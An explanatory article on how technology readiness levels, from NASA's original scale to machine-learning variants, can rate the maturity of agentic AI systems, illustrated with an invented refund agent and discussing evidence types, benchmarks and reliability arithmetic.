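# Technology readiness levels for agentic AI: how to judge what is deployed, emerging or still future

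## What are technology readiness levels, and what is an agentic system?

A technology readiness level (TRL) is a number from 1 to 9 that describes how far a technology has progressed from an idea to a proven product. At level 1, researchers have reported the basic principles behind it. At level 9, the finished system has worked in real use. NASA devised the scale for spacecraft, and defence departments, research funders and companies have since adopted it for technologies as different as propellants and software.

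Agentic systems, or agents, are AI systems that take actions as well as produce answers. They search files, send messages, write and run code, book tickets or steer machines. People can easily confuse an agent that a research group has shown working once with one that a firm is trying out on a few customers, or one that a business has relied on for a year. Readiness levels help distinguish these because a rating depends on where people have tested a system and what they found.

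### From NASA to European research funding

Stan Sadin, a NASA researcher, devised the scale in 1974. It had seven levels at first. They were not formally defined until 1989, according to the *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress. The top level in 1989 was a system validated in space. During the 1990s NASA expanded the scale to nine levels, and the top three now distinguished between a prototype tried in space, a finished system that had passed its tests, and a system that had flown real missions.

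The levels spread next to defence. In 1999 GAO reported that weapons programmes that used immature technology were more likely to run late and over budget, and it recommended wider use of the levels. According to its *Technology Readiness Assessment Guidebook* (2023), the US Department of Defense endorsed the scale in 2001, issued its first handbook in 2003 and revised the guidance in 2005, 2009 and 2011. MITRE's *TMaF Quick Start Packet* (2026) links to a newer edition of the guidebook, from February 2025. The levels also bear on a legal requirement. Before a major US defence programme can enter full engineering development, an official must certify that its technology has worked in a "relevant environment" (discussed below).

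The European Space Agency issued its own handbook in 2008, which NASA (2023) lists among the main guides. The International Organization for Standardization published a standard for the scale, ISO 16290, in 2013. The European Commission then adapted the wording for Horizon 2020, the research funding programme it launched in 2014. Applicants for such funding now have to judge which level their project will reach.

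NASA's level 9 required a "flight proven" system, whereas the Commission's more general version requires one proven in an "operational environment". The broader wording lets assessors apply the scale to software that isn't used in flight, but they have to decide what each product's operational environment is.

### The nine levels

The Department of Defense publishes one table of levels for hardware and another for software. The definitions are nearly the same, but the tables list different evidence for each level. Agents are mostly software, so the evidence below comes from the software table, with a few items from the hardware one. Researchers have also written AI-specific versions of the scale. The last column describes the same invented agent, which handles refund requests for an online shop, at each level.

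| TRL | Definition | Typical evidence | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles observed and reported | Research articles, an early laboratory model of the basic concept | Papers report that language models can choose a suitable tool for a request in plain language |
| 2 | Concept or application formulated | Analytic studies, small pieces of code, comparisons with rival approaches | A design note proposes that a model decide on refunds; a short script tries the idea on made-up requests |
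| 3 | Proof of concept for the critical function | Laboratory results on separate components, with partly representative data | The model alone sorts a few hundred old requests into "refund" and "no refund" |
| 4 | Components validated together in a laboratory | A stand-alone prototype that solves a full-scale synthetic problem or processes fully representative data | Model, order lookup and a dummy payment tool work together on a developer's computer |
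| 5 | Components validated in a relevant environment | Realistic problems, simulated links to existing systems, defined performance requirements | The agent works in a copy of the shop's order system, on requests as messy as real ones |
| 6 | Prototype demonstrated in a relevant environment | Tests of a near-final version for reliability, throughput and security; an analysis of how the test setting differs from the real one | A near-final agent gets through a replayed week of traffic, with fraud attempts and outages, and no real money moves |
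| 7 | Prototype demonstrated in the operational environment | Critical properties, including security, measured against requirements in real conditions | The agent handles live requests from a small share of customers |
| 8 | Actual system complete and qualified | Tests of every function, full documentation, no serious defects still open | The final version passes its acceptance tests and the shop approves it for general use |
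| 9 | Actual system proven in operation | Reports from real use, and a working process for repairing defects that appear in production | The agent has handled the shop's refunds for months, and the records show how well |

A level summarizes evidence, and the Department of Defense states that it does not measure the validity of a design. A rather limited agent could therefore reach level 9 if the shop asked only that it settle the simplest tenth of requests.

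### Laboratory, relevant and operational environments

The department's guidebook describes the environment as perhaps the hardest part of the definitions to interpret. In a laboratory, developers control everything, so an agent works with prepared inputs and dummy tools, and no customer is waiting. The department defines a relevant environment as one that simulates "both the most important and most stressing aspects" of real operation. For the refund agent, these would include customers who lie, payment systems that go down and the rush after Christmas. An operational environment is the real setting, with real users, data and consequences, where testers look for design problems that nobody thought to simulate.

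Authorities disagree on how demanding a relevant environment should be. *AI Watch* (Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues, 2022), a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that rates a range of AI technologies, describes the environment for level 5 as typical and "not necessarily stressing". Suppose the refund agent has handled a month of ordinary requests in a copy of the shop's system. It could reasonably be rated level 5 on the European reading, but not on the American one until somebody has tried to cheat it. The stricter reading seems better for agents, since any system open to the public will meet people who want to misuse it.

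The American reading also requires more than a single good demonstration. The department wants results that cover the full range of intended uses, or tests of the important uses with results extended to the rest by accepted methods of analysis. Extending results works for an aircraft wing, because engineers can use aerodynamics to calculate how the wing will behave at speeds they have not flown. It is much harder for an agent, because no theory as well established as aerodynamics predicts, from the requests an agent has handled well, what it will do with an unfamiliar one.

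Between level 6 and level 7, a system moves from a simulated setting to the real one. At level 7, the refund agent's mistakes send real money to the wrong people, rather than just taking up its developers' time. GAO places the main commitment of resources around this step. It says a technology should normally reach at least level 6, and preferably level 7, before an organisation starts to develop a product around it. GAO also warns that if a project is still below level 7 at its preliminary design review, the organisation risks approving a design that will not stay stable.

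The step from level 8 to level 9 keeps the same setting but changes the source of the evidence. Level 8 rests on designed tests, which can only contain the difficulties their designers foresaw, while level 9 rests on a record of use. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues point out that general use may reveal flaws or safety problems serious enough to force a system's withdrawal, after which assessors may have to reconsider one or more of its levels. For most purposes these two steps matter more than the other six, because each exposes a system to conditions its developers did not choose.

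### Who makes the assessment, and what they look at

Ratings come from a formal procedure called a technology readiness assessment. GAO describes it as a systematic, evidence-based evaluation of a system's critical technologies, which are the parts that the system needs to do its job and that are new or used in a new way. The Department of Defense's examples from past US systems include algorithms that let an unmanned aircraft sense and avoid obstacles, and a neural network that identifies unexploded ordnance. In the refund agent, the model's judgement about who should get a refund needs assessment, but the shop's payment software doesn't need a new one because it has been running for years.

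The manager of the programme usually assembles the team, which typically consists of three to five specialists who know the relevant fields and do not work on the programme. Where nobody fully independent is available, a separate review board may check the team's work. GAO divides the work into five steps:

1. Plan the assessment and choose the team.
2. Identify the critical technologies.
3. Compare the evidence for each one with the definitions of the levels.
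4. Write the report.
5. Use the findings, for instance to decide whether to proceed, switch to a more mature alternative or relax the requirements.

The evidence consists of test data, analytical reports and other programme documents. The team also has to judge which level a result supports, because the Department of Defense concedes that the definitions "often fail to account for all situations".

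GAO developed its procedure with more than 180 experts between 2013 and 2019. It published the guide in January 2020 and reissued it with revisions a month later. Kimmel, Beauchamp and colleagues (2020) wrote NASA's own guide, which came out six years after NASA's agency-wide study of how its staff were using the levels.

A technology readiness assessment does not forecast cost or schedule, and the department's guidebook says it may not address reliability or system safety. That omission matters considerably for an agent with access to other people's money. Defence bodies use separate scales for some of what the assessment leaves out. MITRE places technology readiness alongside manufacturing readiness and users' willingness to adopt a system, and in August 2025 the department announced a standard for "human readiness levels".

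The guidebook also warns that contractors may overstate the maturity of their technology when competing for a contract, and a company selling an agent has much the same incentive. GAO does consider self-assessments useful for developers tracking their own progress. A developer's announcement that its agent is ready for use is at best a self-assessment of this kind, and readers should weigh it accordingly.

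### Agents and harnesses

An agent consists of an AI model and the software around it, which together observe an environment, choose actions, take them and respond to the results. Responding to the results separates an agent from a program that answers a question and stops. The refund agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, decides that a refund is due and tells the payment system to send it. If the payment fails, the agent reads the error and either tries again or passes the case to an employee.

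The model itself only takes in text, images or other data and produces an output, such as a request to look up order 4471. The surrounding software, called the harness, carries out the lookup, returns the result to the model and keeps a memory of earlier steps. It also supplies the standing instructions (the prompts), gives the model its tools, and sets the limits and permissions that determine what the agent may do without asking anyone.

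Two agents with the same model can therefore differ greatly in readiness. One version of the refund agent may only draft a decision for an employee to approve, while another may pay out up to £500 unsupervised. Months of success with the first version are weak evidence about the second, so a rating should name the version of the model and harness, the task, and the permissions. Readiness also depends on the setting. Driverless trains already run on some underground lines, as Martínez-Plumed and colleagues note, but the same technology may not be ready for general railways.

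### Four tiers of capability

"Agent" covers such a wide range of systems that a single rating for all of them would mean little. A rough division into four tiers makes the question manageable:

- Perception: the agent takes in information from its surroundings and interprets it. An example is an agent that reads photographed receipts and extracts the date, the shop and the amount.
- Action: the agent changes something, in software or in the physical world. The refund agent belongs here.
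- Coordination: several agents divide a task between them, as when one writes a piece of software, a second tests it and a third reviews the result.
- Population scale: thousands of agents or more interact, so that the outcome depends on the group and not on any one agent. An example would be an online market in which most buyers and sellers send agents to bargain for them.

These four tiers are a working division. No published scheme appears to rate exactly the same four, and their borders are loose, since an agent that acts must also perceive. The closest match is the list of seven AI categories in the report by Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, which includes perception, planning, physical interaction, and social abilities. Their social category covers both small groups of negotiating agents and large swarms. The four tiers separate these because they can fail in different ways. When a team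 of three agents fails, an engineer can usually find the mistake by reading their messages. In a market of many thousands of agents, prices may collapse even if every agent works as its owner intended, so tests of individual agents cannot establish that the market is ready.

### Deployed, emerging and future

Here, "deployed" means TRL 8 to 9, "emerging" means TRL 4 to 7, and "future" means TRL 1 to 3. These ranges match one of the groupings used by Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, in which levels 8 and 9 cover the market and deployment, levels 4 to 7 cover development, and levels 1 to 3 run from a first idea to a proof of concept.

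The same report also groups the levels differently, by test environment. Levels 1 to 4 are tested in the laboratory, 5 and 6 in simulated conditions, and 7 to 9 in the real world. An agent at level 7 therefore already deals with real customers, but it counts as emerging because it is still a prototype. Even if a company opens an unfinished agent to millions of people, the agent remains at level 7 at most until the finished version has passed its tests.

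"Emerging" is the broadest of the three words. It covers both a prototype on a developer's computer and a live trial, so it helps to give the level number as well. "Future" can mislead because it sounds like a date. A level records the evidence that exists on the day of the assessment and does not estimate how long the next step will take. An agent at level 3 might reach level 7 within months, or never.

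## How have readiness levels been adapted for AI?

A readiness rating is based on past tests, so it holds only as long as the tested system stays the same. This is rarely a problem for spacecraft parts. A valve that passed its vacuum tests in March is the same valve in June, and another made from the same drawings will behave almost identically. Such consistency is much less certain in AI systems, so researchers have proposed several changes to the scale.

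### Why learning systems fit the scale badly

NASA designed its levels for equipment that does the same thing each time. Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026) point out in *RAIL* that AI systems depend on data, give varying outputs and are sensitive to changes in their surroundings, so a system that passed laboratory tests may get worse unpredictably after release.

In ordinary software, a programmer writes down the rule that customers have 30 days to return an item, and a tester can read it. A learned system picks up its behaviour from examples instead. In *Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems*, Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2022) argue that this often makes isolated repairs impossible, citing the principle "changing anything changes everything" from earlier work on machine learning. If the shop adds a line about damaged shoes to the refund agent's prompt, the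 agent may also start to treat late parcels differently, which testers would miss if they checked only how it handles shoes.

A single success is less informative when an agent's outputs vary. Suppose the agent decides a certain kind of borderline request correctly eight times out of ten. It will get a single request right 80% of the time, but it will get ten in a row right only about 11% of the time (0.8 to the power of 10, if the errors are independent). Assessors therefore need to know how many attempts a reported success is based on.

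Conditions also shift after release. Lavin and colleagues describe a NASA project that uses a model to detect meteors in footage from hundreds of cameras. At the stations in Australia and New Zealand, fireflies and other insects caused false detections. Sometimes users cause the shift. In a project on detecting cancer in tissue samples, the same researchers worried that pathologists would submit mainly the slides they found hardest, giving the model a different mix of cases from the one it was trained on.

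Agents pose a further difficulty because many businesses that run them rent the model from a provider, who can replace or adjust it after the agent is deployed. A shop's agent may then make different decisions even though the shop has not changed its harness, tools or refund policy.

The levels still follow the same order, but assessors have to be more careful about what they are rating and when a rating expires.

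### Readiness-versus-generality charts

To settle what to rate, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues draw a chart for each technology that plots TRL against generality, meaning the range of tasks and conditions the technology must handle. They introduced this method in the first edition of their report, in 2020, and kept it in the 2022 revision. Their simplest example is a cleaning robot. Robots that vacuum floors are in many homes and stand at level 9. A robot that also picks up objects and puts them back, wipes walls and works around people and pets would rate much lower, although a shop might sell both as "cleaning robots".

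Assessors start a chart with the horizontal axis, which shows generality. They arrange versions of the technology so that each one covers everything the previous one did and more. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues consider both how many different situations the technology handles and how much conditions may vary within each one (a speech recogniser, for example, might have to cope with background noise). No standard scale of generality exists, so they usually derive the steps from the technology's history. For self-driving cars, they borrowed the six levels of autonomy defined by the US road safety agency.

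For each step, the assessors then look for the highest TRL that any company or research team has reached. The report uses the best performer instead of an average because competitors quickly copy digital techniques. Finally, a panel of specialists reviews the ratings, and any remaining doubt or disagreement is shown as a vertical bar instead of a point. The line joining the points is only a visual aid, since both axes show rank order and a position halfway between two steps has no meaning.

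The chart for negotiation agents, which are programs that bargain without human help, shows how widely the ratings can vary. In 2022 the report put them at level 9 for markets with fixed rules and similar participants, where trading bots were already common. If the rules were complicated and could change, the rating fell to between 3 and 5. If the participants also differed in their aims and abilities, and might include people who lie, it fell to between 1 and 3. No single level describes how ready negotiation agents were, which is why Martínez-Plumed and colleagues assign a level only to a technology at a stated generality, and why Vasquez and colleagues call a readiness statement "ill-defined" until someone specifies its scope.

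A chart for the refund agent might look like this, with invented ratings:

| Step | What the agent must handle | TRL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Undamaged goods sent back on time to one shop | 9 |
| 2 | Every refund request at that shop, including disputes and attempted fraud | 7 |
| 3 | Every refund request at any shop that signs up, each with its own order system and rules | 4 to 5 |
| 4 | Any customer-service task at any of those shops | 2 |

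The agent has settled simple returns for a year, which supports level 9 for that step. It is handling the full range of requests in a live trial with a few customers, which supports level 7. For other shops, the developers have only tried it on a partial copy of one other order system, and they disagree about whether that was realistic enough for level 5. Step 4 exists as a design note. A salesperson could truthfully say "our agent is at level 9", and a buyer with a different order system could easily think this applied to step 3, use in other shops.

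Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also suggest that a steep drop in a chart after the easy steps points to a need for new fundamental research. A flat line at a middling TRL may mean that the remaining obstacles are safety, ease of use or public expectations. They present these as rules of thumb that may not fit every case.

The method leaves a lot to judgement. According to the report itself, there is often more than one sensible way to order the steps, so two teams could draw different charts from the same evidence. The steps are also specific to each technology, so step 2 for translation can't be compared with step 2 for cars. The best-performer rule suits a report on the state of a field, but a buyer needs the rating of the product on offer, which may be well below that of the best performer.

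When Martínez-Plumed and colleagues rated negotiation agents, they assumed full autonomy to avoid adding a third axis for the degree of automation. But many business agents work under supervision, and a supervised version of the refund agent might reach level 9 at step 2 while the unsupervised one is still at level 7. The simplest remedy is probably to draw a separate chart for each set of permissions.

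### One rating for all of "agentic AI"

Some published ratings give the whole field a single number. Envisioning's *Agentic AI*, an undated web page from a technology research institute, rates agentic AI at TRL 6 out of 9. It defines the technology as AI that plans, decides and adapts without constant human input, and its examples include systems that manage investment portfolios, assistants that complete complex tasks, and research agents.

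Level 6 stops short of real use, yet Envisioning writes that at this level agentic systems "are being deployed in various applications", which would put them at level 7 at least. Envisioning's rating of 6 is therefore too low for those deployed agents. It may well be too high for the technology as Envisioning defines it, namely agents that handle unfamiliar situations in complex environments with minimal oversight. Justifying a 6 for such agents would require demonstrating a near-final prototype that does all of this under realistic conditions, and Envisioning's page names no such prototype.

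Levels are ranks, so even if the 6 is meant as an average, it may not describe any actual agent. If half of all agents were at level 9 and half at level 3, the average would be 6, but none would be at level 6, the stage of testing a prototype in a simulated setting. Trading, one of Envisioning's examples, covered nearly the whole scale by itself in the 2022 chart for negotiation agents.

A single readiness number doesn't help anyone decide whether to use a particular agent, though it may be enough for someone scanning a hundred technologies to choose which to read about.

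### The Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels

Generality charts help assessors decide what to rate, but they don't cover how a development team gets from one level to the next or what it should do when a finished system changes. Lavin and colleagues, who include researchers from NASA's Frontier Development Lab, Nvidia, Spotify and several universities, tried to address both with their Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels. The levels run from 0 to 9 and describe how a team should work as much as how mature its system is.

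| Level | Stage | What the team does | What the review checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First principles | Sets out the idea, the mathematics and a research plan | Whether the idea is sound and possibly useful |
| 1 | Goal-oriented research | Runs small experiments on sample or synthetic data | Scientific rigour |
| 2 | Proof of principle | Tests the method in simulated conditions and writes formal requirements | Whether the results support the earlier claims and others can reproduce them |
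| 3 | System development | Turns research code into a sturdier prototype | Software practice and version control |
| 4 | Proof of concept | Tries the technology on real data from a possible application | Practical use, data quality, security and privacy |
| 5 | Capability | Hands the work from researchers to a mixed product team | Whether the research checks are complete and everyone agrees on the product's requirements |
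| 6 | Application development | Brings the code up to product standard | Code quality, legal compliance and ethics |
| 7 | Integration | Connects the technology to existing systems | Data pipelines and test suites |
| 8 | Mission-ready | Tests the final form, partly alongside live operation | Every requirement, before a panel of all the interested parties |
| 9 | Deployment | Monitors and maintains the system in use | At regular intervals, whether any part should go back |

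Lavin's level numbers don't correspond exactly to NASA's. Vasquez and colleagues match Lavin's level 2 with TRL 3 and level 4 with TRL 5, so a developer who claims "level 5" should say which scale they are using.

Every level ends in a gated review, where reviewers either approve the technology for the next level or give the team a list of what is still missing. At level 0 the only reviewer is the head of the research group. Later panels include engineers, product managers and eventually users. The reviewers also go through an ethics checklist at each level. For every requirement, the team calculates a risk by multiplying the probability of failure by the component's importance on a scale from 1 to 10. A component with a 20% chance of failing and an importance of 9 therefore has a higher risk score (1.8) than one with a 50% chance and an importance of 2 (1.0).

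The team records its progress on a "TRL Card", which lists the owners, the reviewers and the current versions of the code, model and data. The card also records what developers tend to know but not write down, such as the assumptions behind the model, biases in the data and unusual cases that cause trouble. It would also be a natural place to record an agent's permissions.

Teams may begin at a higher level if they use an existing model, but they may not skip a level once they have started. One project in the paper, an app that recognises recyclable rubbish, started at level 4. Lavin and colleagues complain that companies usually take a pretrained model, adjust it on their own data and release it, which skips levels 5 to 7. A developer who builds an agent in a week from a rented model and a few tools can easily skip the same levels.

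### Switchbacks

Lavin's scale differs most from NASA's in how it handles backward steps, called switchbacks. A switchback returns a component to an earlier level, where it has to meet that level's requirements and pass its reviews again. Retraining a model on more data counts as a switchback only if the team also repeats those checks.

Some switchbacks follow from a discovery. For example, if a team finds that a vision algorithm needs a better camera than the final product will have, the algorithm goes from level 6 back to level 3 to be tested again with the cheaper camera. Reviewers can also order a switchback, often because priorities or funding have changed. The third kind is built into the process. If a team changes any component of a deployed system, the system must return to level 7 or earlier. For larger revisions, the paper provides a standard route from level 9 to level 4.

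If the provider replaces the model under the level 9 refund agent, the agent goes back to level 7, because a component has changed even though the shop changed nothing. At level 7 the team tests the new version on a "golden dataset", a fixed set of old requests with known correct decisions, and on scripted scenarios such as a customer who claims twice for one parcel. At level 8 the new version runs in "shadow mode", where it makes decisions on live requests without moving any money, and the team compares its decisions with those of the old version. If the results are good, the team releases the new version to a small share of customers first. If the tests show that it now wrongly refunds delivery charges, the team sends it back to be fixed. The old version can stay in service in the meantime if the provider still offers the old model.

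That last condition is a weak point when the scheme is applied to agents. Lavin and colleagues wrote mainly about teams that train and run their own models and can choose when to change them. If a provider withdraws a model at short notice, the shop may have to choose between using an agent that is officially at level 7 and switching it off. If the provider changes a model without announcing it, nobody will order the switchback. The monitoring that the paper requires at level 9, which includes a continuous record of inputs and outputs, might reveal the change, but only after some customers had been affected.

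The evidence that the method works is mostly testimony. Lavin and colleagues describe their own projects, from meteor detection to particle physics, and say repeatedly that problems would have gone unnoticed without the framework. They don't compare these projects with similar ones that didn't use it. They are modest about its abilities, though, likening it to "a pilot's checklist, not autopilot".

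Outsiders also find the scale hard to apply, because much of what the reviews examine is internal to the developer. In *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders*, a systematic medical review, two reviewers rated each published study on a nine-level scale adapted for machine learning. They could use only what the studies reported, and if they could not tell which of two neighbouring levels applied, they chose the lower one. Buyers of commercial agents similarly depend on what developers disclose, and could sensibly do the same.

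### Separate dimensions and the minimum rule

A system can do well in every test and still be unusable, for example because the company has no legal right to the data. Eljasik-Swoboda, Rathgeber and Hasenauer (2019), in *Assessing Technology Readiness for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning based Innovations*, therefore split readiness into parts. They were extending the READINESSnavigator, a commercial tool for assessing new products, which already rated intellectual property, integration and manufacturing separately. Manufacturing made little sense for software, so they replaced it with six dimensions:

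- Specification: how clearly the team has defined the task and what would count as success.
- Algorithm: whether the team has chosen a suitable method, tested it on real data and tuned it.
- Data existence: whether the necessary data exist or the team has a way of collecting them.
- Data format and quality: whether the team understands the data and has checked them for errors and bias.
- Data legality: whether the team may use the data for this purpose.
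- Expert knowledge: whether the team has found the right specialists and recorded what they know.

Some levels depend on others. For instance, an algorithm can't rise above level 4 until the team has good-quality real data.

The overall rating is the lowest rating in any dimension. This rule seems to have come with the READINESSnavigator, since Eljasik-Swoboda and colleagues describe it as how the tool already works and don't derive it separately. The rule makes sense because each dimension covers something that can stop a launch by itself, however strong the others are. If the refund agent scores 8 on everything except legality, where it scores 2, the average is 7, but the shop still can't use it. Lavin and colleagues apply the same principle to components, rating a system at the level of its least mature part. Vasquez and colleagues later used the minimum across both dimensions and components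 in their unified scale.

The result of a minimum rule depends on which dimensions are scored. In the READINESSnavigator, assessors may leave out any dimension they consider irrelevant, and leaving out the weakest one raises the overall score under such a rule. The scales also differ in length. Data quality has five levels and data existence has nine, so a product with perfect data quality would get no more than 5 overall unless somebody converted the scores. Eljasik-Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge that their tool did not yet do this. Simple conversion would turn level 3 of 5 into 5.4 out of 9, but nobody has shown that the two represent the same degree of maturity.

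Another difficulty is that level 8, at the top of the legal scale, requires a supreme court ruling that explicitly permits this use of the data. The paper says companies need not wait for one before they launch, which is sensible, but a strict minimum rule would keep nearly every product off the top level.

The team tried the extended tool on 25 ideas for AI products. None had been fully built and marketed at the time, and there was no control group, so the team does not claim to have proved that the tool improves results. The trial took place at a mainly technical firm, and the most useful observation may be that technical ratings there were typically higher than those for the market, intellectual property or data law. In the project closest to launch, using the tool revealed that nobody had defined a concrete learning target, and the team corrected this before development began.

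The six dimensions are too few for agents, since none covers what the system is allowed to do or how it behaves when someone tries to trick it. Later schemes have added more dimensions. For example, a defence scale includes governance and human readiness.

### Do readiness targets reward narrow systems?

All these schemes can be used to set targets, and targets can distort research. A team that has promised a funder level 7 within three years can get there by improving its system or, usually more easily, by narrowing the task. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues observe that a technology stuck at level 7 may become a level 9 product once its developers reduce its scope, as happened with robot vacuum cleaners. They warn of the dangers of "an excessive focus on TRL" in AI development and connect this focus with the criticism that current AI technologies lack generality.

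Narrow systems such as robot vacuums can be useful, and a refund agent that handles only simple returns has fewer opportunities to do damage than one that handles everything. A narrow system at level 9 suits a buyer with a narrow problem. The objection to narrow systems matters more to research funders, who may believe they are paying for progress towards broader abilities when they are getting a series of separate level 9 products, none able to do the others' work.

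In the report's charts, each step in generality includes the previous ones, so another specialised product doesn't move the curve. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues count progress towards transformative AI as a shift of the whole curve up and to the right, which means that more general versions become more ready. A funder could apply this by setting each target as a readiness level and a generality step, such as level 7 at step 3, and by defining the steps itself before any applicant has a reason to make them easy.

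## What evidence shows that an agent is ready?

Somebody still has to decide whether an agent has reached a target such as "level 7 at step 3". The developer may offer a video of the agent at work, a benchmark score, the records of a trial or a letter from an auditor. These differ mainly in how much of the test the developer controlled. For a video, the developer picks the task, the conditions and which attempt to show, whereas in real use customers pick the tasks and every attempt is part of the evidence.

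### Seven kinds of evidence

The table gives the highest level that each kind of evidence can support. These limits follow from the definitions of the levels, but they are a working proposal, since no official guide appears to set them out in this form.

| Evidence | What happens | Highest TRL | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The developer shows the agent completing tasks of the developer's choice | 4 | How often the agent fails, and on what |
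| Benchmark | The agent attempts a fixed set of tasks with an agreed method of scoring | 5 | Whether the tasks resemble the real work |
| Realistic simulation | A near-final agent works in a copy of the real system, with difficult customers, faults and attacks | 6 | Difficulties that nobody thought to simulate |
| Pilot | A prototype handles a limited amount of real work under close supervision | 7 | How the final version copes with all of the work |
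| Field trial | The final version does the full range of real work for a fixed period, with pass marks set in advance | 8 | Rare failures and slow changes |
| Monitored production | The agent is in regular use and somebody checks the outcomes | 9 | How it would do with other tasks or permissions |
| Independent audit | An outsider checks or repeats any of the above | Same as the evidence audited | Whatever that evidence leaves unknown |

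These are upper limits, so a pilot does not support level 7 if the agent sent a tenth of its refunds to the wrong people.

The official definitions of levels 6 and 7 also use the word "demonstrated", which causes some confusion. In those definitions, it means that testers measured a prototype against requirements in a specified environment. A product launch demonstration usually has no requirements and no count of failures, so it shows only that the parts can work together.

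Production use supports a level 9 rating only if somebody checks the outcomes. Suppose a shop judges its refund agent by the number of complaints. Customers it wrongly refuses will complain, but those who get money they aren't owed probably won't. The shop could lose money on wrong refunds for a year while complaints stay low.

An audit has no level of its own because it changes how far people can trust the evidence, not what the evidence is about. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft from the benchmarking consortium MLCommons, keeps the two separate. It proposes a profile that states what one deployed agent may do, where, how independently and under what controls. This claim keeps the same form at three levels of assurance. At the first, the institution compiles the profile from its own documents. At the second, it tests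 the agent in its own environment, and at the third, a qualified outsider runs the same tests. A test must be able to refute each part of the claim. For example, if a bank claims that an employee approves every important action, logs showing that employees approve everything by reflex would count against it. A profile lapses after a set period, or sooner if the bank significantly changes the model, tools or credentials.

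Reviewing documents alone can establish rather little about whether an agent is ready. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) rates released agents from 0 to 7 "stripes" and separately records how strong the evidence is, from documentation up to independent testing. Naik and colleagues applied the scheme to 30 public agents using only code and documentation, and no agent could earn more than two stripes without evidence from runs. Seventeen earned one stripe, one earned two, and the other 12 remained undecided because the AI models judging them had not seen the necessary files. The levels have not yet been validated, but the two-stripe limit seems sensible because code can show that an agent has a spending limit, but only a run can show that the limit holds when a customer tries to get round it. A developer's own well-recorded field trial is therefore better evidence of an agent's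 readiness than an outsider's review of its documentation.

### What a benchmark score can support

Benchmarks are cheap to run and easy to compare, so developers quote them often. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues sketch how benchmark results might count towards a readiness level. Some benchmarks fit level 5 if they test components, or level 6 if they test a complete autonomous system. Those for self-driving cars can count as operational test platforms, which would support level 7. Some contests on Kaggle, a website for predictive modelling competitions, use real cases and produce models that developers could apply directly. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues accept such contests as evidence for level 8, but leave a systematic mapping of benchmarks to levels for later work.

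This mapping is too generous for agents. A predictive model can be tested on recorded cases because its predictions don't change the record, but an agent's actions affect what happens next. If the refund agent asks a customer for a photograph of a damaged shoe, an old record can't supply the photograph the customer would have sent. Recorded requests can be used to test single decisions, but testing how the agent handles a whole case requires a simulation or real customers.

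Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also conclude that a system should have to score much higher than 70% to pass. They suggest 99%, for example, because so few errors leave little room for a whole category of failures. In their example, a face recognition system that scores 70% might be good enough for some applications, which could look like proof of level 7. But if most of its errors come from one kind of input, such as noisy pictures, the system is ready for clear pictures but not for pictures in general.

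A 99% threshold reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If 1% of refund requests are fraudulent, an agent that approves every fraudulent one can still score 99%. Assessors should therefore set separate thresholds for the categories that matter most. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues add that developers may fit a system to the benchmark instead of the real problem, in which case a system at level 7 would never reach level 9.

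Simulations come closer to real work. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, tested models as customer-support agents at an invented online retailer of computer parts. Their employer, Surge AI, built the simulation, and people with customer-support experience wrote its 150 tasks. The best model in December 2025 failed about 40% of them. Developers have since released much stronger models, so that figure is out of date, but the failures show what a realistic setting can reveal. Several models searched for graphics cards by "Vortex Labs", found nothing because the database spelled the brand as one word, and told the customer that the shop didn't stock them. Another model had to find support tickets that belonged under "returns". It missed one from a parent who wanted a refund for a child's unauthorised purchase, even though the parent had mentioned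 that the package had arrived.

Even this simulation was easier than a real shop in that customers could not argue, change their story or lose patience, because each task began with one message and ended with the agent's final response. Under the stricter American interpretation of a "relevant environment", a perfect score would probably not be enough to place an agent at level 6.

### The arithmetic of reliability

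High thresholds matter especially for agents because a task may involve many steps, and one bad step can spoil the result. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, the agent completes an *n*-step task with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, it would complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
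| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

An agent that has to complete 100-step tasks 99% of the time would need a success rate of about 99.99% per step.

A related calculation gives the number of tests needed to show that an agent is reliable. An agent with a true success rate of 99% passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability 0.99 to the power of *n*. This probability first falls below 5% at 299 tests, so assessors need 299 straight successes to be 95% confident that an agent's success rate is at least 99%. If the agent fails once, they need 473 tests in total. Showing 99.9% reliability at the same confidence level takes 2,995 straight successes.

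Most small benchmarks therefore can't show 99% reliability. Even an agent that completed all 150 of the retailer's tasks would have shown a success rate of only about 98% at the same level of confidence.

Assessors should also allow for the uncertainty in a test score. If the refund agent gets 495 out of 500 requests right, its score is 99%, but its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 97.9%. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a method from the AI data company Scale AI for approving agents for business use, qualifies an agent only if this lower figure meets the target.

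These calculations assume independence, and real agents depart from it in several ways.

Long tasks can be easier than the formula suggests, because an agent may notice and repair a mistake, while the formula counts a task as failed at the first error. In tests by Ritchie and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched for a customer using an email address it had invented. When the search failed, the model corrected itself using other details.

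Successes also cluster by task. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mehta (2025) cites results from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, where agents based on the older model GPT-4 succeeded 60% of the time on a single attempt and 25% of the time on all eight of eight attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been 1.7% (0.6 to the power of 8). The agents must have been able to do some tasks almost every time and others hardly ever, which helps a buyer who can tell in advance which tasks are which.

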